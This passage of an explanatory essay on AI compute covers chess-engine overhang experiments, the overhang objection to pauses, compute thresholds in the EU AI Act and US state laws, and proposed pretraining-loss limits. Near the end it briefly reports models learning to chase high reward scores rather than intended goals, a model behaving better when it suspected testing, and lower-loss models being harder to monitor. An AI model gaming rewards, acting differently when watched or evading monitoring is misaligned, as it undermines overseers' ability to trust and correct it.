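The table also overstates what was possible in the past because it counts only one successful run. At 25 days per attempt, a researcher with two cards could have tried about 15 designs a year. The LessWrong post *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* finds it hard to name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. Researchers in 2002 lacked the cards, the images and several of the methods.

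### Old and new programs in chess

Testers can rerun some of the history of computer chess, unlike that of image recognition, because old programs still work and a new one can be slowed down to imitate an old computer. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the LessWrong user hippke (2020) tested how slow a computer running Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could be and still play at Kasparov's level.

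The test limited how many positions Stockfish could examine and measured its strength in thousands of games against older programs and slower versions of itself. By hippke's estimate, an ordinary 486 desktop processor from 1994 would have been enough. The overhang was about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used Stockfish speeds measured on old processors instead of general speed ratings. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs of the time reached that level on ordinary PCs only around 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years.

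The value of compute depended greatly on how much the program already had. Halving Stockfish's compute from 17 million positions per move lowered its rating by 14 Elo points, while halving it from 8,500 lowered it by 335. The newer program's advantage also shrank at very low speeds.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that such tests mix two kinds of progress in software. Some improvements help on any computer, while others help mainly on the bigger computers for which programmers wrote the newer program. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate them with two measurements:

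- With the old program on its original hardware, how little compute does the new program need to beat it?
- With the new program on modern hardware, how much compute does the old program need to beat it?

If the advantage is the same factor in both measurements, the curve has shifted in parallel. A larger factor in the second means the gain grows with scale. For the steeper method in the example above, the factor would be 10 at the old budget of 10^18 FLOP and 40 at the new budget of 10^20 FLOP.

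The second measurement was difficult. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that the gap is large but not how large. A post in the TalkChess thread *The future of computer chess* reports that a 2020 Stockfish easily beat Fruit 2.1, a program from 2005, while using a thousandth of the thinking time. If that is right, the gain at modern speeds exceeds 1,000-fold, but the post gives no data.

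A comparison of two closer rivals, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, worked better. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Good home processors became eight times faster over the same period, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three. Measured in Elo, the faster hardware closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. The comparison used games of 30 seconds or less, so the result might differ at tournament speed.

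Other studies attribute more of the progress to hardware. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites a 2022 study by Adamczewski that held processor speed fixed and found that hardware had mattered about twice as much as software. The blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* finds the same ratio using Robert Hyatt's tests of his program Crafty. Fifteen years of software changes added 360 Elo points on the same machine, while a thousandfold increase in speed would have added about 800. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* attributes roughly half of the progress over four decades to hardware, based on very noisy data.

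| Comparison | Period | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | history of chess programs | about two-thirds |
| Hyatt's Crafty | 1995 to about 2010 | about two-thirds |
| AI Impacts | four decades | about half |
| hippke's Stockfish 3 and 13 | 2013 to 2021 | 30% to 50% |

Much of the disagreement may come from the different periods studied. Doubling the speed added about 80 rating points for Crafty but far fewer for Stockfish on a fast modern machine, so hardware's share of the gains should fall as computers improve. As in the image studies, the result also depends on which cause the researcher counts first.

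### Where trained models differ from chess programs

These experiments are good evidence that a compute overhang can exist. A home computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level in 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to do it. But Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of quick games, which they could not have played on the computers of 1997, so they may not have been able to develop the program then.

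This gap is wider for neural networks because they must first be trained. By hippke's estimate, the neural chess program Leela could have played at a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium processor, though Stockfish needed only about half as much compute to do the same. Training Leela on such a machine would have been infeasible. A reader of Christiano's post made the same point about Go. KataGo, a modern neural program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with very little search, and older programs can't match it even on a large cluster. The reader attributed most of that strength to hardware that made training practical, because the search methods were old.

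The chess results therefore concern compute used during play, and their factors of 32 or 1,000 are not estimates of how much training compute a new method would save. Christiano replied that returns to research in one kind of software are still some evidence about others. That evidence is weaker if people study chess because its progress has been unusually steady. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites a survey by Sherry and Thompson in which about half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all.

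### The overhang objection to a pause

Critics of proposals to pause AI development or cap the size of training runs argue that a limit would create an overhang. Chips would get cheaper and methods would improve while the limit lasted. When it ended, developers could use all these gains at once, and society would have less time to test the new models and adapt to them than if progress had been steady.

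The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* criticizes people who argue this way for often not making clear whether they think a pause would do net harm or would only help less than it seems to. An example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that training compute would normally grow fourfold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. Effective compute then grows 1,728-fold in three years. Now suppose instead that a cap holds training compute constant for those three years and then ends overnight.

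| What happens under the cap | Growth during the cap | Jump when it ends | Shortfall compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and research continue as before | 27-fold | 64-fold | none |
| Budgets stop growing, and chips only get cheaper | 27-fold | 2.2-fold | 29-fold |
| Research also takes twice as long for the same gain | 5.2-fold | 2.2-fold | about 150-fold |

The first row is the strongest case for the objection, but even there capabilities are lower for three years and end up no higher than they would have been without a cap. To show that the cap does net harm, a critic has to argue that the harm from the sudden jump outweighs the benefit of the delay, or that the cap pushes later progress above the old trend.

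The size of the jump depends mostly on spending. A commenter on the same essay assumed three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, and calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. Barnett's figure of 1.3-fold a year for computing speed per dollar gives only the 2.2-fold increase in the second row. The rest of the jump would have to come from bigger budgets, which companies would have less reason to approve if they could not train larger models. They might still buy chips to serve customers, and could later use those chips for training.

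Methods would also have to keep improving. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that they would, because researchers find new methods in many small runs and most proposals would stop only the very large ones. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of the team that classed inventions as compute-dependent or compute-independent disagrees, writing that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's survey partly supports both views, since the experiments behind the transformer used little compute and those behind the Chinchilla rule used a lot. A cap on the largest runs would probably leave much of the research intact. But some problems appear only in larger runs. Researchers could not discover these until the cap ended, and the time needed to solve them would spread out the jump.

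One reader of the essay *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a cap could raise capabilities above the old trend. Laboratories that could not make progress by adding compute would search harder for efficient methods, some of which would also work at larger scale. The author is skeptical, because laboratories already have good reasons to look for such methods.

Limiting compute for experiments as well as for the largest runs would directly slow the search for methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving chips from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In its example, a company's share of compute for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. It roughly estimates that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. Reallocation would slow the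 growth of an algorithmic overhang but leave a compute overhang, because the company in the example could more than triple its compute for capabilities research by moving the chips back.

The size of the jump when a limit ends also depends on what is limited. Under a cap on compute, developers can use better methods as they find them, so only compute accumulates. Under a cap on pretraining loss, both compute and better methods would accumulate. With the growth rates above, a three-year cap on loss could end in a 1,728-fold jump, but a six-month cap would end in one of only about 3.5-fold. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a loss cap that lasts at least a few months and judges it good but weaker than other ways to slow progress.

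A government that still controlled the limit could raise it gradually. Doubling it every six months would match the old growth rate of fourfold per year and spread the 64-fold increase over three years. This would remove the jump, though better methods would still add to the growth.

Gradual release fails if the limit collapses, for example because a country leaves the agreement. *AI pause will likely backfire* calls a global pause highly unlikely and expects a temporary one in some countries. A critic in the comments replied that advocates want a first pause as a stopgap while governments negotiate stronger international rules. The disagreement is more about politics than about scaling curves, since the size of the overhang and the speed of its release depend on who still controls the chips when the pause ends.

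## What each explanation implies for compute governance

Governments that want to supervise AI development mostly focus on chips, because the other ingredients are hard to control. Anyone can copy a method or a dataset, and researchers can move abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons to regulate compute: regulators can detect it, restrict access to it and count it, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

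Large training runs are also expensive. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 10,000 of these processors more than nine months and cost about $140 million at $2 per processor-hour. Few organizations can afford such a run, and it would be hard to hide. A developer can also calculate how much compute a run will use before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

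None of this makes compute dangerous in itself. Regulators count operations as a stand-in for what a model can do.

### The thresholds in force

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on evidence such as test results and the number of users.

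California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. Under SB 53, frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

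The laws differ in which operations they count. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The preamble of the EU's Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs could therefore have a higher compute count in Europe than in California.

### How long a fixed threshold keeps its meaning

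Suppose that a legislature sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have some worrying ability. If better methods divide the compute needed by r each year, then after t years

compute needed for the same ability = 10^26 / r^t

| Years after the law | Methods never improve | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
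| 2 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 5 | 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 |

If all progress came from moving along the curve, the threshold would always correspond to the same level of ability. But if the curve shifts at the rates in the table, which come from Epoch AI's survey of language models, a developer could match that ability with a tenth of the compute after about two years at the survey's lowest estimate, or about one year at its best guess.

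The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. By December 2026, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in that month would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower rate and 5 × 10^22 at the faster one. The second figure is below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses in its 2025 guidelines as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

The Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. But a threshold that followed a tenfold yearly improvement would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in two years. A 10^24 FLOP run costs about $1.4 million at the prices above, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. Regulators would have to supervise far more developers, or keep a higher threshold and accept that the rules don't cover some models with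 the worrying ability.

A threshold meant to identify the leading developers should instead rise over time. As their budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models, so regulators would have to raise it to keep the list of covered developers short. Whether 10^26 is becoming too high or too low therefore depends on whether the law is meant to target a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day.

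### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of falling compute requirements. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, can reach a higher level with the compute it has.

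The two effects occur together, so a smaller developer can reach the leader's old position without closing the gap. The table compares a 250-fold parallel shift with the steeper method from the earlier two-exponent example, for a leader with 10^26 FLOP and a rival with 10^24. Both give the rival the same benefit.

| Method | Rival's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
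|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100-fold |
| 250-fold parallel shift | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 100-fold |
| Steeper method | 2.5 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 250-fold |

The rival passes the leader's old level with either new method, so the access effect is equally strong. The steeper method also strengthens the performance effect because it widens the leader's advantage, as in the overhang example. The LSTM and transformer experiments suggest that the most important inventions are of the steeper kind. If so, better methods give more developers access to old abilities while increasing the largest developers' advantage in effective compute.

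A larger advantage in effective compute does not always mean a larger gap in performance. On the hypothetical curve used earlier, with a floor of 1.0, the difference in loss between the two developers falls from 0.19 with the old method to 0.12 with the steeper one, because both developers' losses are closer to the floor. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on which abilities emerge between those two losses.

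The performance effect means that new dangers will probably appear first in the models of the few developers with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that it is especially important for these developers to test their models and share what they find. The access effect means that supervising these developers gives governments only limited time, which they should use to prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap.

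### How quickly others catch up

The amount of time depends on how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, MIRI, 2025) estimates this rate for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that level.

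The median slope gives the 16-fold yearly improvement listed in that survey. A subjectively weighted average of the levels implies about 60-fold, or a halving of the compute needed every two months. At these rates, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after seven to ten months.

One objection is that a few inefficient early models can produce most of such a steep slope. The first model to reach a level often uses more compute than it needs, because its developers are in a hurry or have split the compute badly between model size and data. Suppose that methods actually improve sixfold a year and the first model used four times the necessary compute. If an efficient model reaches the same level two years later, the apparent rate is 12-fold a year, compared with 24-fold if it arrives after one year and 96-fold if it arrives after six months. One inefficient run therefore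 distorts the slope more when the models at a level span less time.

The objection weakens the estimate more as a measure of invention than as a guide to policy. If the first developer wasted compute, its followers can still match it with much less. The same applies to distillation, which helps followers much more than leaders. A regulator worried about access should therefore expect catching up to be faster than progress at the frontier. But the 60-fold figure is a poor basis for planning because it depends heavily on the choice of weights.

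### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter for selecting models that regulators should examine more closely, because it correlates with capability and outsiders can verify it early in a model's development. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not decide which precautions a developer must take. Evaluations of the selected models would determine them instead. Heim and Koessler also recommend updating the thresholds and adding other measures over time.

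Sara Hooker, who introduced the idea of the hardware lottery, judged compute thresholds less favorably the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the thresholds governments have implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two before. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so she sees little basis for choosing one threshold over another. She would prefer thresholds that adjust automatically to current models, combined with other indicators of risk.

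They disagree less about the facts than about how much a filter has to do. Wrongly including a harmless model causes some paperwork, which an evaluation can cut short, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is never evaluated, so there is no second chance to catch it. Heim and Koessler's defense therefore depends on dangerous models staying above the compute threshold. This was a reasonable assumption in 2024 because the most capable models were also among those trained with the most compute.

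### Frontier models below 10^26

The assumption looked much weaker after Kaplan's article of December 2026, because most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes the article in detail. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute is now a much worse measure of a model's ability than pretraining loss. He adds that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

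A new model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be treated as follows:

| Law | Threshold | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |

California would still treat the company as a frontier developer if it had trained another model above the threshold, but SB 53 requires a report before release only for frontier models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would bring the example back under supervision, though the table of falling requirements suggests the fix would not last.

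In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir_Nesov points out that because Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods would cut this to about a third. If he is right, the state laws cover Anthropic's best models for now, but a developer with the newer methods could match Fable 5 using almost exactly the threshold amount of compute.

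Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. In the same discussion, backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. At the H100 speed assumed above, a hidden site with 1,000 processors would need almost eight years for a run of 10^26 FLOP but less than ten months for one of 10^25. A method that needs a tenth of the compute can thus make an impractical secret project practical, and publishing the method would help such a project.

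Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company uses most of its chips for work other than the final training run of one model, such as running experiments and producing synthetic data. A threshold on single runs does not count the experiments, so a company could have far more compute than its rivals and still release only models below the threshold.

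### Limits based on pretraining loss

A compute threshold limits the horizontal axis of the compute-performance curve, so any shift of the curve changes the performance it permits. Pachocki's proposal would limit performance, the vertical axis, instead. In the example from the first part of this history, the old learned method reached a loss of 2.0 at about 10^21 FLOP and the improved one at 10^18. A limit at 2.0 would stop both at the same performance, although the old method would have used about a thousand times more compute.

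Pachocki regards modern AI mainly as a way of harnessing what a model learns by predicting text, and he wants developers to use pretraining loss, or equivalently perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards. This measure summarizes broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than most tests, and can be taken before reinforcement learning begins. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first common limit should be or when it should start.

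The proposal responds to the weakness of compute thresholds. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. In Anthropic's data, as reported by 机器之心, an internal model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4. A limit between the two losses would have stopped the newer model however little compute it used.

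Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He illustrates this with OpenAI's published losses and scores on the same index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
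| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A compute threshold might not have ranked OpenAI's models any better, since outsiders guess that GPT-4.5 was one of the largest training runs of its time.

His second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse. They normally lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss. If they changed that schedule, or trained partly for a different objective, they could report a higher loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers pay for the finished model and do not care about its pretraining loss. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way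 that auditors could more easily detect.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. An auditor would notice this trick, but other cases are ambiguous. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to split text differently, and either change can affect the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden ability.

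Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. As evidence, he cites an automated test for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. Four models that went through later training at about the same time scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest.

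Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. The largest was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior. Models with a lower loss also carry a risk, because OpenAI found that they can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. But Kaplan expects better base models to produce better monitors too, and on balance worries more about unrestricted reinforcement learning.

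Pachocki himself acknowledges the first objection and three other difficulties: losses are hard to compare between companies, loss does not correspond to particular dangers that a test could check, and nobody knows the floor. OpenAI and Anthropic already measure loss on different text and in different units, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test collection. They worry more that reinforcement learning on existing base models might be enough to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, and that such a system could build better ones despite the limit.

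Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, an arrangement both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to. These measurements reflect the dangers more directly than loss does, but they come later. A regulator can know a run's planned compute before it starts and its loss when pretraining ends, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model has them. That delay is a reason to keep a compute threshold for notification even if other limits determine what a developer may do.

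### What a limit on chips would slow

Thresholds apply to individual models, whereas export controls and some proposed agreements limit the total number of chips a developer has. The two explanations of progress imply different effects for these chip limits.

Suppose a limit leaves one country with a tenth of its rival's compute, and both countries' compute still grows fourfold a year. If methods don't improve, the limited country stays 20 months behind, the time its rival takes to grow tenfold. If methods also improve threefold a year in both countries, the gap is still tenfold, but the limited country is only 11 months behind. If instead invention depends on compute, so that the limited country's methods improve only twofold a year, and it cannot copy its rival's, the combined gap in compute and methods grows by half each year.

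| Assumption about methods | Gap in effective compute after three years | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10-fold | 20 months |
| Equal improvement in both countries | 10-fold | 11 months |
| Slower improvement with fewer chips | 34-fold | 17 months |

The compute limit slows only scaling in the first two rows, but in the third it also slows invention, so the gap grows every year. Gains that increase with scale would widen the gap further.

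Kaplan's view of compute as a research resource supports the third row, as does the Chinchilla work, which required large experiments. Publication and theft support the second row, since a country that can copy methods does not have to discover them. Many discoveries also take too little compute for any practical limit to prevent them. At the H100 speed assumed above, a single processor could repeat all the experiments reported in the original transformer paper in about 28 hours.
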